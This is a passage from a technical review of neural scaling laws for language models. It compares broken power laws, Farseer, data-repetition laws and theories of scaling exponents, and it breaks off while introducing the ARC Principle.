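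Underestimating the floor flattens the curve in the same way as a positive c, so the squared term is evidence of a changing exponent only if the floor is known accurately. No study appears to have tested the quadratic law on held-out language-model runs at much larger budgets. For now, the law is more useful for detecting curvature than for forecasting.

### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly, a technique they borrowed from astrophysics. With one break, and x for whatever resource is growing, the formula is

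L = E + K·x^(−s)·[1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f)]^(−fΔ)

The local exponent of the reducible loss is s well before the break at x₁, s + Δ/2 at the break and s + Δ well after it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. The middle 80 percent of the change takes an 81-fold increase in x when f = 1, but only about a 55 percent increase when f = 0.1. Setting Δ = 0 removes the break and gives the ordinary power law with a floor.

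Unlike the quadratic, a broken power law approaches a fixed exponent at both ends. It can also describe a loss that rises and then falls again as models grow, which happens in some experiments. But each additional break adds three constants. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so a good fit alone is not evidence that the breaks are real. They suggest holding out the largest available runs from the fit and using them to choose the number of breaks.

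A sharp break is also nearly impossible to forecast from data that ends before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 repeats at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415 examples. Benchmark scores, which often follow S-shaped curves, have the same problem.

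### Model size and the number of experts

An exponent can also depend on another resource. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, including dense baselines and mixture-of-experts models with up to 512 experts. Writing N for active parameters and X for the number of experts, the core of their law is

log L = d + a·log N + b·log X + c·log N·log X

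With c = 0, model size and expert count each have their own power law, with exponents −a and −b. The law has no floor, so these are slopes of the total loss. With the interaction term, the exponent for experts becomes −b − c·log N. The fitted c was positive, so adding experts helps large models less than small ones. Clark and colleagues also fitted the benefit of experts separately at each model size, and it fell roughly linearly with log N, as the interaction term implies. Without that term, the law's predictions for some losses were off by more than 0.2. The full version also lets the benefit level off at very high expert counts.

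This law also has a turning point, at log N = −b/c, where extra experts stop helping. Beyond that model size, they increase the predicted loss. If a developer adds experts as model size grows, so that X = N^k, the interaction term becomes ck(log N)². The law is then quadratic in log N and has the same weakness when extrapolated far beyond the data.

Given the later results of Krajewski and colleagues, at least part of the interaction came from training every model on the same amount of data, not from the architecture.

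### A data exponent that depends on model size

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, let the data exponent vary with model size. At the Chinese company StepFun they trained about 1,000 models and fitted a law they call Farseer:

L = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−A(N))

U, B and A each have the form exp(a·N^g + b), so the law has nine constants, compared with Chinchilla's five. Loss is in bits per character. For a given model size N, loss still falls as a power of the data, but the exponent A depends on N. In the fitted formula, A falls from 0.42 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.31 at one billion, 0.21 at 6.4 billion and 0.14 at 25 billion.

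These exponents were estimated from the drop in loss between pairs of runs with the same model size, where one run used √2 times as much data as the other. Subtracting the two losses cancels everything that does not depend on data, including the loss floor, so errors in estimating the floor affect these exponents less than most of those in earlier studies.

Large models can gain more from extra data than small ones, despite their lower exponent. Going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.006 bits per character at 0.2 billion parameters, and by about 0.013 at 6.4 billion. The small model has already learned most of what it can, while the large model's data term shrinks slowly and is still sizeable. Farseer therefore recommends more tokens per parameter as the compute budget grows, whereas the Chinchilla rule of thumb stays at about 20.

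The data exponent and its coefficient are fixed if neither A nor B depends on N. Even then, Farseer is not quite the Chinchilla law, because U(N) is a different kind of curve and has no separate floor. For very large models, the predicted loss approaches a value near zero, which cannot be right for ordinary text. The formula may describe models of realistic size well, but it is not reliable in the limit of very large N.

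Other experiments also suggest that the data exponent varies. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits Farseer to 117 runs on computer code, and the fitted constants imply a data exponent of 0.35 at 0.2 billion parameters and 0.26 at one billion. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found data exponents near one third in five language models with about 10 million to a billion parameters, and the exponents fell as model size increased. In their image classifiers, however, larger models in each family had higher exponents, so the exponent does not always fall with size.

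Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted a separate curve in D to the Chinchilla runs for each model size. Most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average squared error was about a sixth of the single formula's. But each model size had its own floor, coefficient and exponent, so a closer fit was almost guaranteed. Some of the spread in exponents is probably due to the usual trade-off between the fitted exponent and the fitted floor.

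### Training on the same text many times

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text by assuming that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. For U unique tokens and R passes after the first, they replace D with an effective amount of data:

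D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

If each pass over the data is worth a quarter less than the one before, R* is 3, and endless repetition is worth at most four times the unique text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the same law to compare two kinds of language model, calls R* a half-life, although R* extra passes deliver 63 percent of the value that repetition can add, rather than the 50 percent that term implies.

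When R is zero or R* is infinite, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Otherwise, the local exponent of the data term falls with every pass. With R* = 3, it is half of β after four passes and about an eighth of β after ten. The exponent never becomes negative, so the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse because it is memorising its training text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, studied that case with hundreds of models of 15 million to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the others as if all their tokens were new. The loss in excess of the prediction grew faster than the number of repetitions, and was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds one term for this:

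L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·[U(1 + R)]^(−β) + P·R·N/U

The last term is zero on the first pass, which leaves the Chinchilla law. Each further pass improves the loss by less than the one before, while the last term adds the same penalty each time. For a given model, loss is lowest when (1 + R)^(1+β) equals βB·U^(1−β)/(P·N). With β near 0.37, doubling the model size cuts the best number of passes by about 40 percent. A version with four constants fits better by letting the penalty grow faster than linearly with R and N.

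Lovelace and colleagues then trained the configuration that each law recommended. The table gives the size, the number of passes and the resulting loss in nats, converted from the perplexities they report. The column for their own law uses the version with four constants.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 280M, 12 passes: 3.23 | 500M, 7 passes: 3.17 | 700M, 5 passes: 3.13 |
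| 500 million, 10^19 FLOP | 390M, 8 passes: 2.94 | 550M, 6 passes: 2.93 | 700M, 5 passes: 2.92 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 700M, 10 passes: 3.02 | 950M, 7 passes: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 2.88 |

Compute doubles between the bottom two rows, while the amount of unique text stays the same. The extra compute raised the loss by 0.08 nats when it was allocated by the Chinchilla law, so the local exponent was negative, but lowered the loss by 0.04 nats when it was allocated by the new law. The recommended 2.2-billion-parameter model was also more than twice the size of any in the main experiments, so this is a modest extrapolation. The gaps in the middle row are small enough to be noise.

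The new law also fits the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own law does. But Lovelace and colleagues kept more of the runs with heavy repetition, up to 64 passes, where the older law is weakest. The penalty depends on the training recipe. Weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the coefficient P by about 70 percent, so P must be remeasured when the recipe changes.

### Do flexible laws predict larger runs better?

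The table compares each flexible law's typical errors with those of a fixed-exponent law. Only the broken power law rows and the first Farseer row show errors for predictions beyond the fitted range.

| Flexible law | What the errors measure | Fixed exponents | Flexible law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken power law | Image classification (ImageNet, ten examples per class), six models, upper half of the data range | 8.5% | 0.5% |
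| Broken power law | Rescaled language-model loss, five models, upper half of the data range | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Interaction with experts | Mixture-of-experts runs left out one at a time | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Farseer | Six held-out runs, up to 25.1 billion parameters | 2.68% | 0.50% |
| Farseer, on code | The fitted runs themselves | 1.03% | 0.82% |

Caballero and colleagues made the most accurate predictions on 69 percent of 72 image tasks and 75 percent of 20 language tasks. The improvement is large for task error rates, whose curves often bend. There was little room for improvement on language-model loss, and the plain power law was more accurate for the smallest of the five models.

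Their results also include clear cases of overfitting. For one image model on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, the prediction error was 8 percent with the plain power law and 19 percent with the broken one. A law with one break has six constants, and some curves have only a few more points than constants. GPT-3's published scores, for instance, cover eight model sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the law to the first seven and predicted the eighth accurately on some tasks, but they note that many other tasks are too noisy to predict this way.

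Farseer's result is the best evidence that a varying exponent helps predict language-model loss. Its error on the 25.1-billion-parameter model was 0.47 percent, although that model is only about four times the size of the largest in the fit. The advantage depends heavily on how the law is fitted. When Li and colleagues used ordinary regression, even with more than 30,000 starting points, Farseer's errors were about ten times larger, which would make it worse than Chinchilla. Counting the embedding table as part of N also more than quadrupled the error at 25.1 billion parameters. A team without a dense grid of runs and the same fitting procedure may therefore do better with Chinchilla's simpler law.

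Results from other groups are mixed. The extra constant in Videau and colleagues' law clearly improved distant predictions on only one of their two grids. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network fitted to the Chinchilla runs. The network nearly halved the error on held-out runs, but they chose those runs at random, not from the largest budgets.

The neural network can be used to check γ because it does not require fixed α and β. Barkeshli and colleagues used it to find the lowest loss at each compute budget, then fitted a power law with a floor to those losses and got a γ of 0.16, compared with 0.178 from the Chinchilla formula. That difference is smaller than the spread among fixed-exponent fits to the same experiments, which gave γ values from 0.155 to 0.199.

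## Why do exponents take the values they do?

Most theories derive a scaling exponent from the structure of the data, so different kinds of text should give different exponents. A newer view derives it from features that nearly all language models share, above all the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. If so, better data and architectures would improve only the coefficients. The newer view predicts the compute exponent of the Chinchilla runs fairly well. But the exponents do change in experiments that vary the data, and nobody has settled the question at the scale of large language models.

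### Dividing up a data manifold

Images and text are represented by many numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but pose, lighting and expression account for most of the difference between photographs of the same face. The possible inputs therefore lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, whose number of dimensions d is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

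In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Sharma and Kaplan derived the parameter exponent α from d. A network with N parameters can divide the manifold into a number of regions proportional to N. The width of each region is then proportional to N^(−1/d), because halving the width in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many regions. Within a region, the network approximates the target with a flat piece, and the error grows as the square of the width. The loss grows as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the width:

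reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d

With 12 dimensions, α is 1/3, and doubling the parameters removes 21 percent of the reducible loss. With 50 dimensions, it removes only about 5 percent.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation on small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could choose the dimension. The relation is harder to test on language, where the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies 53 dimensions and Chinchilla's 0.34 implies 12. The two exponents differ partly because only the Chinchilla fit includes a floor. With the exponent this uncertain, even a good measurement of the dimension of text would be a weak test of the theory. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that text consists of discrete tokens, which have no obvious manifold.

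Zoubeirou a Mayaki gives formulas for a target of any smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The parameter exponent is α = 2s/d, or 4/d when s = 2, and the data exponent is β = 2s/(2s + d). These worst-case bounds imply β = α/(1 + α), so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters.

### When the exponent is exactly one

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) calls this regime resolution-limited, because the network improves by resolving finer detail. The paper contrasts it with a variance-limited regime, in which the error comes from random fluctuations and the exponent is 1 regardless of the data.

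Barkeshli and colleagues consider a model that estimates the probability π of each of V tokens by counting how often that token occurs in D draws. Each estimate has a variance of π(1 − π)/D. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so the expected excess loss is about (V − 1)/(2D). Doubling the data therefore halves the excess loss. Bahri and colleagues make a similar argument for very wide networks trained on a fixed dataset, where the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to one over the width.

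A small network with plenty of data should be variance-limited, meaning that its loss is close to the best its size allows and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D. The Chinchilla formula cannot describe this because it uses the same data exponent, β, for every model size. The Farseer data exponents do rise as models get smaller, but even the highest, 0.42, is far below 1.

### Spectra and feature learning

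One can also split the variation in a dataset into independent directions and rank them by variance. In many natural datasets, the variance of the k-th direction falls as a power law, k^(−(1+ρ)). *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) studies a model that starts with N random features and learns only how to weight them. The model captures roughly the N highest-variance directions. The variance of the remaining directions adds up to a loss proportional to N^(−ρ), so the parameter exponent is ρ. The number of training examples limits the model in the same way, with the same exponent, so parameters and data should grow in proportion. Once the model has captured the last direction in the power law, its loss levels off.

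Real networks also change their features as they learn. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) examines whether this affects the exponent for training time. With fixed features, a network learns each direction in feature space at a rate proportional to its variance, so after time t it has learned the directions whose variance is above about 1/t. If the part of the target in directions with variance below λ shrinks as λ^h, the loss falls as t^(−h).

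A task counts as hard when h is less than 1. The target then lies outside the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the untrained network, so the network's initial features could express it only with infinitely large weights. On hard tasks, feature learning raises the time exponent from h to 2h/(1 + h). For example, an exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.2 becomes 0.33. The exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks, where h is close to 0, and stays the same on easier tasks, where h is above 1.

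A network that learns features learns the remaining directions faster the more it has already learned. This acceleration continues on hard tasks but levels off on easy ones. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the difference with small networks that fitted functions on a circle and with image classifiers. It is unknown whether predicting text is hard in this sense. Every modern language model learns features, so the result doesn't by itself imply that any of them has a better exponent than the others.

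### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, assumes that a model learns many separate skills and acquires each one completely or not at all. The k-th most common skill helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model with n skills has learned the n most common ones, and the loss from the missing skills is proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the scaling exponent α equals a.

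When data is the limit, a model can learn a skill only if it sees some minimum number of examples. The k-th most common skill appears about D·k^(−(1+a)) times in D tokens, so the number of skills with enough examples grows as D^(1/(1+a)). This gives a data exponent of β = a/(1 + a).

Michaud and colleagues predict the same relation between α and β that the manifold bounds give as a worst case. With α = 0.34, β should be 0.25, close to Chinchilla's original 0.28. However, β is larger than α in every refit of the Chinchilla runs and in the results from Kaplan and colleagues, contrary to the prediction.

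Michaud and colleagues tested the theory by grouping tokens according to how a language model would have to change to predict them better. They tentatively identified the groups with skills, and the frequencies of the groups fell off at about the rate the theory predicts from the measured α. But that α came from fitting Pythia, a family of open language models, without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including a floor nearly doubles the exponent and greatly improves the fit, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

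### Deriving the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text. The first is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance, falling as n^(−c) for tokens n positions apart. The second is how much a longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^(−g).

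A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In D tokens of text, chance fluctuations are proportional to D^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect correlations up to a distance n* at which (n*)^(−c) equals D^(−1/2), so n* grows as D^(1/(2c)). If it makes good use of everything within that distance, the only loss left to remove comes from the text beyond it:

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−g) = D^(−g/(2c))

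For example, if g = 0.3 and c = 0.9, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.6 times as long and cuts the reducible loss by about a third.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured g as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted data exponents are between 0.14 and 0.19. When they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, the loss fell at about the predicted rate, especially with long contexts. The theory also predicts that the curves of loss against data for different context lengths will coincide when the data is rescaled by n^(2c) and the loss by n^g, and they did.

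The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it isn't fully independent of the networks. Nobody can compute the entropies directly for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained transformers. The prediction also assumes that the model's architecture lets it make good use of the context within reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, which would then have a different exponent on the same text.

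### Random graphs and simplified language

Apart from the variance-limited case, these theories start from some regularity in the data, usually a power law. But Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in the loss without a power law in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph, where each step goes to any neighbouring node with equal probability. They then moved towards real text in stages, starting with bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, followed by text generated by a one-layer transformer and then by a two-layer one.

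| Training data | α | β | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | – |
| Random walk, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | – |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3.18 |

The exponent α halves from bigrams to real text. Nearly all of the fall occurs in the first step, and the last two values are equal, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic. The data exponent β changes less. On the random walks, both exponents depend on the size of the graph.

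The training recipe also affects the exponents. The runs in the table used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With the standard rules, α on real text was about 0.35 instead of 0.50, though those runs also had longer contexts and larger batches. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that with ideal training at every size, the power law in parameters might disappear, because training often fails to find solutions that small models could represent.

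### The universality hypothesis

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper that Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT published in June 2026, argues that the exponents are fixed. In physics, a universality class is a group of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Liu and Gore propose that current language models form such a class, with the law

L = E + c_τ·τ^(−1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

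Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the network's width, and ℓ is its number of layers. Data and architecture affect only the three coefficients, and a different mechanism produces each exponent.

The one-third power comes from softmax. A network gives each possible token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the network has to push the scores far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, work out how long this takes. Let b be the typical spread of the scores. Once b is large, most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the top two tokens nearly tie, and the share of such cases is proportional to 1/b. The loss is then proportional to 1/b, and its slope to 1/b². Since training widens the spread at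 a rate proportional to the slope,

db/dτ ∝ b^(−2), so b ∝ τ^(1/3) and the reducible loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

The derivation requires b to be large but still well below the spread needed to fit the data. In a one-layer network, Liu and colleagues found the one-third power when one token was usually much more likely than the rest, but something closer to exponential decay when the probabilities were nearly even. Using Chinchilla's loss floor of 1.69 nats, they estimate that fitting text requires a spread of at least 6.9, which is above the threshold of about 4.6.

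Measurements on language models support this exponent well. When Liu and Gore fitted it freely to checkpoints of four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37, and OLMo, another open model family, behaves similarly. However, partway through training, the scores in Pythia stop spreading while the loss keeps falling at the same rate, which doesn't fit the derivation. Liu and colleagues suspect that by then the weights are turning towards better directions instead of growing, but they have no derivation for that case.

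Loss falls in inverse proportion to a model's width because of superposition. A language model represents many more features, such as topics or grammatical roles, than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss also falls as 1/m (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). They report strong superposition in four families of open models. If a model represented only the most frequent features, without overlap, the exponent would instead depend on how common the features are, as in the data-based theories.

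The inverse relation between error and depth comes from averaging across layers. If many layers make roughly the same correction with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports signs of this in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the middle layers made small updates of similar size, and successive updates were only weakly correlated. If the layers instead followed one smooth path, their updates would be correlated, and their error could fall as 1/ℓ³.

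The same paper fits a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 to the Chinchilla runs. The depth estimate makes an exponent of 3 unlikely but is too imprecise to establish that the exponent is 1. In the paper's toy networks, even layers that imitated a smooth path had an exponent near 1 early in training and reached 3 only later, so an exponent of 1 could also result from too little training.

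It is less clear why layers should behave so similarly. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, attribute it to the softmax inside attention, which lets every layer focus on the same relevant tokens. In one of their toy tasks, a network must find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax attention, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ towards a floor for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, which cannot ignore irrelevant tokens, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers. On an easier task, copying the label of the best match, linear attention had depth exponents that depended on the data, while softmax attention needed only one layer.

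However, the toy network makes averaging almost inevitable, because every layer receives the same unchanged examples and the output is the mean of the layers' predictions. A looped layer here would repeat the same prediction, so extra passes would add nothing. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of inverse-depth scaling in less restricted versions, but caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

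### From three exponents to the Chinchilla law

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Under this law, keeping the ratio of width to depth constant as the parameter count N grows gives the lowest loss for each N. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so α = 1/3. When a model sees each token once and the learning rate stays roughly constant, training time is proportional to data, so β = 1/3. The usual formula then gives γ = 1/6, or about 0.167.

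This value is within the range of 0.155 to 0.199 from the Chinchilla fits. α is also close to one third in those fits, but β is 0.41 or more in most of the refits. Liu and Gore put the best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla at about 64. Any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent, so the law is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little.

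The law also predicts that experts and loops mainly change the coefficient c_ℓ. Most of the comparisons of mixture-of-experts and looped models are consistent with this prediction.

### What would refute universality?

Liu and Gore fitted exponents of one third to the Farseer runs and report good agreement, but Li and colleagues described the same runs with a data exponent that falls as models grow. A good fit is therefore not enough to decide between the two laws, and nobody seems to have compared them on held-out larger models.

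Changing the data tests universality more directly, and several results already seem to count against it. Bansal and colleagues got a clearly lower data exponent when they switched to machine-made translations. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and observed exponents about half as large as one third. Liu and Gore reply that such exponents belong to early training, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat and softmax has little effect. Cagnetta and colleagues also made data the only limit, while the one-third law concerns training time on a stream of new text.

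The simplified-language experiments are a problem for inverse width. Within each series, only the width grew, from 128 to 4,096, and all four kinds of text used the same vocabulary. If the loss fell as 1/m, α would be about 0.6 to 0.9 for all four, depending on the width. (It would exceed 0.5 because most of a narrow model's parameters are in the embedding table.) But α was 0.98 for bigrams and 0.50 for real text. Liu and Gore could answer that bigram text, with a loss floor of 5.40 nats, is too unpredictable to belong to the class.

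That answer may be right, but the hypothesis can't be falsified if every exception is assigned to another regime. Testing universality requires a way to identify a model's regime without using the exponent. The spread of the scores could identify it for training time, and the correlation between successive layers' updates could identify it for depth. One could then train the same architecture on two texts with clearly different values of g/(2c), in a single pass and for long enough that the scores are well spread. If the exponents late in training still differed, the one-third law would not be universal for language models.

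The hypothesis does allow for better use of depth. The depth term is inversely proportional to depth only while layers average out one another's errors, so a design whose layers built on one another's results would belong to another class. If the depth term falls as ℓ^(−v) and the laws for width and time stay the same, choosing the best shape for each N gives α = v/(2v + 1).

| Depth exponent v | α | γ |
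|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.143 |
| 1 (averaging) | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 3 (smooth path) | 0.43 | 0.188 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.200 |

Even perfect use of depth cannot raise γ above 0.2, because width and training time still limit the loss. But moving from averaging to a smooth path would be valuable. If an averaging design and a smooth-path design performed equally well at 10^20 FLOP, the smooth-path design would have a compute multiplier of 3.6 at 10^25 FLOP.

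The increase from 0.1113 to 0.1168 that Chen and colleagues measured doesn't look like that step, since both values are well below 0.167. If the other two laws are unchanged, these values would correspond to depth exponents of only about 0.25 and 0.28. One possibility is that standard transformers use depth even less effectively than averaging would, as the curse of depth suggests, and that the new design recovers part of the loss in effectiveness. The universality class would then describe well-built transformers, and ordinary ones would fall short of it. Alternatively, an underestimated loss floor could lower both values, and model shapes far from optimal could make a better coefficient look like a better exponent.

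Telling these apart would require training both designs at several depths for each of several widths and fitting a depth exponent for each design. If both exponents were 1, the result would be consistent with universality, and the reported gap in γ would need another explanation. If the standard transformer had an exponent of 1 and the new design had a clearly higher one, the new design would belong to another universality class. Chen and colleagues' experiment, which made models wider but not deeper, shows that the effect comes from depth but doesn't measure the depth exponent.

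## What does it mean to call a squared term a special case?

A squared relation is a power law with an exponent of 2, so y ∝ x² can always be written as y ∝ x^p. Doing so adds no information about an AI system until someone measures p or explains where it comes from. The squares that come up in discussions of AI scaling vary widely in how well they are supported. Attention computation grows as the square of sequence length, which follows from counting pairs of tokens. The square that relates training compute to model size is an estimate that is roughly right. The idea that capability grows as the square of recursion depth so far has neither an established derivation nor a precise measurement behind it.

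### One law inside another

One law is nested in another if fixing a constant in the second produces the first. The law y = a·x^p becomes y = a·x² when p = 2 and a straight line through the origin when p = 1. Likewise, setting k = 1 in the law of Videau and colleagues produces the Chinchilla formula.

The log-quadratic law also has a squared term, but it is not a case of x^p because it squares the logarithm of compute. On log-log axes, x² is a straight line with a slope of 2, while the squared logarithm makes the line curve. The ordinary power law is a special case of the log-quadratic law, obtained when the coefficient of the squared term is zero.

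A law with p free never fits the data worse than the nested law with p fixed at 2, because the fit can always set p to 2. Researchers usually use a likelihood-ratio test to judge whether the improvement is more than luck. They fit both laws and double the difference between their log-likelihoods. A law's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted law assigns to the data. If the true value of p is 2, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

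Besiroglu and colleagues ran such a test on all five Chinchilla constants at once. Fixing the constants at their original unrounded values lowered the log-likelihood by 42 compared with the free fit. If those values were correct, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 10^16 tries, so this special case clearly failed. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because with noisy data, exponents of 1.8, 2 and 2.2 may all pass.

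### A 2 that comes from counting

Attention compares each token in a passage with the others. A passage of n tokens has n² pairs, or about half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones. Halving the number changes the coefficient but leaves the exponent at 2.

The operation counts that Kaplan and colleagues give for a transformer show how this square enters the total. Besides the usual 2N operations for the parameters, each token takes 2ℓdn for attention over the passage, where ℓ is the number of layers and d the width. For all n tokens together, that makes

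compute = 2Nn + 2ℓdn²

Only the attention term is an exact square, so the local exponent of total compute changes with passage length. With N = 12ℓd², the attention term is n/(12d) times as large as the parameter term. In a model of width 1,600, it adds only 5 percent to the parameter term at 1,024 tokens, and the local exponent of the total is 1.05. The two terms are equal at 19,200 tokens, where the exponent is 1.5. At 192,000 tokens, the exponent is 1.91. Someone who measured total compute on short passages would find an exponent close to 1, which is consistent with a squared attention term.

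A different attention design can change the power of n. If each token attends only to the nearest 500 tokens, the computation for attention in long passages is proportional to n. If each token attends to √n tokens, the power is 1.5. The form n^p is useful for comparing these designs, but the design determines p, so p doesn't need to be estimated.

### Compute and model size

The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter also produces a squared term. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N². For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, that is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

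This square depends on the assumption that data should grow in proportion to model size. Under the compute-optimal split of the Chinchilla formula, D grows as N^(α/β). Putting this into C = 6ND gives

C ∝ N^(1+α/β)

In the exponent 1 + α/β, the 1 comes from counting operations, since every parameter is used in the computation for every token, and α/β comes from a curve fit. The relation is a square only when α = β.

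| Source of the power | α/β | Power of N | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, measured | – | 1.37 | 23× |
| 217 Chinchilla runs, Huber loss | 0.79 | 1.79 | 62× |
| Chinchilla refit, 2024 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 89× |
| Exact square | 1 | 2 | 100× |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.21 | 2.21 | 160× |

The value of 1.37 is the inverse of the allocation exponent, 0.73. The formula 1 + α/β would instead give 1.80 with the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters and data. Their law uses training steps and batch size instead of tokens, so the power of N is 1 + 0.076/0.76 + 0.076/0.21, or about 1.46, where 0.076 is the exponent for parameters, 0.76 for steps and 0.21 for batch size. A square would require quite different values, and α = β would not guarantee it. Whether 2 is a special case, and of what, therefore depends on the general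 law one starts from.

The spread of values in the table mostly reflects how hard the power is to measure, so the table doesn't show that the power varies between AI systems. The three Chinchilla values come from the same experiments, and most of their distance from Kaplan's value is due to counting and tuning.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the allocation exponent with a standard error of 0.018, which gives a 95 percent interval for the power of about 1.8 to 2.1. This interval includes 2. Using the same fitting method, Hoffmann and colleagues originally published an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. That corresponds to a power of 2.20 and would have excluded 2, but it resulted from a fitting error. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because Czech and colleagues fit a slightly different selection of the same runs and got 1.79, just outside it.

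Small departures from an exponent of 2 matter most over a long extrapolation. If a developer starts at 20 tokens per parameter and makes the model a thousand times larger, the ratio stays at 20 under an exact square, falls to 14 under the 2024 refit and rises to 88 under the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that even at Chinchilla's own scale, the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with the refit.

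Some theories give a power of 2 because parameters and data have the same exponent. This is true of the solvable model of Maloney and colleagues, and Liu and Gore derive an exponent of one third for both. In the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues, β = α/(1 + α), which makes the power 2 + α. With the α from the 2024 refit, the power is 2.35, well outside the interval. The square is therefore a reasonable working rule here, with some theoretical support and an error of perhaps 10 percent in the power.

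### The ARC Principle

For recursion, the most explicit proposal for a general power is the ARC Principle, which Michael Darius Eastwood (2026) published himself. It concerns systems that work repeatedly on their own earlier output. Let R be the recursion depth, meaning the number of successive steps. Suppose that capability grows as R^p, and that the gain from each step is proportional to current capability raised to the power q. The ARC Principle relates the two exponents by

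p = 1/(1 − q)

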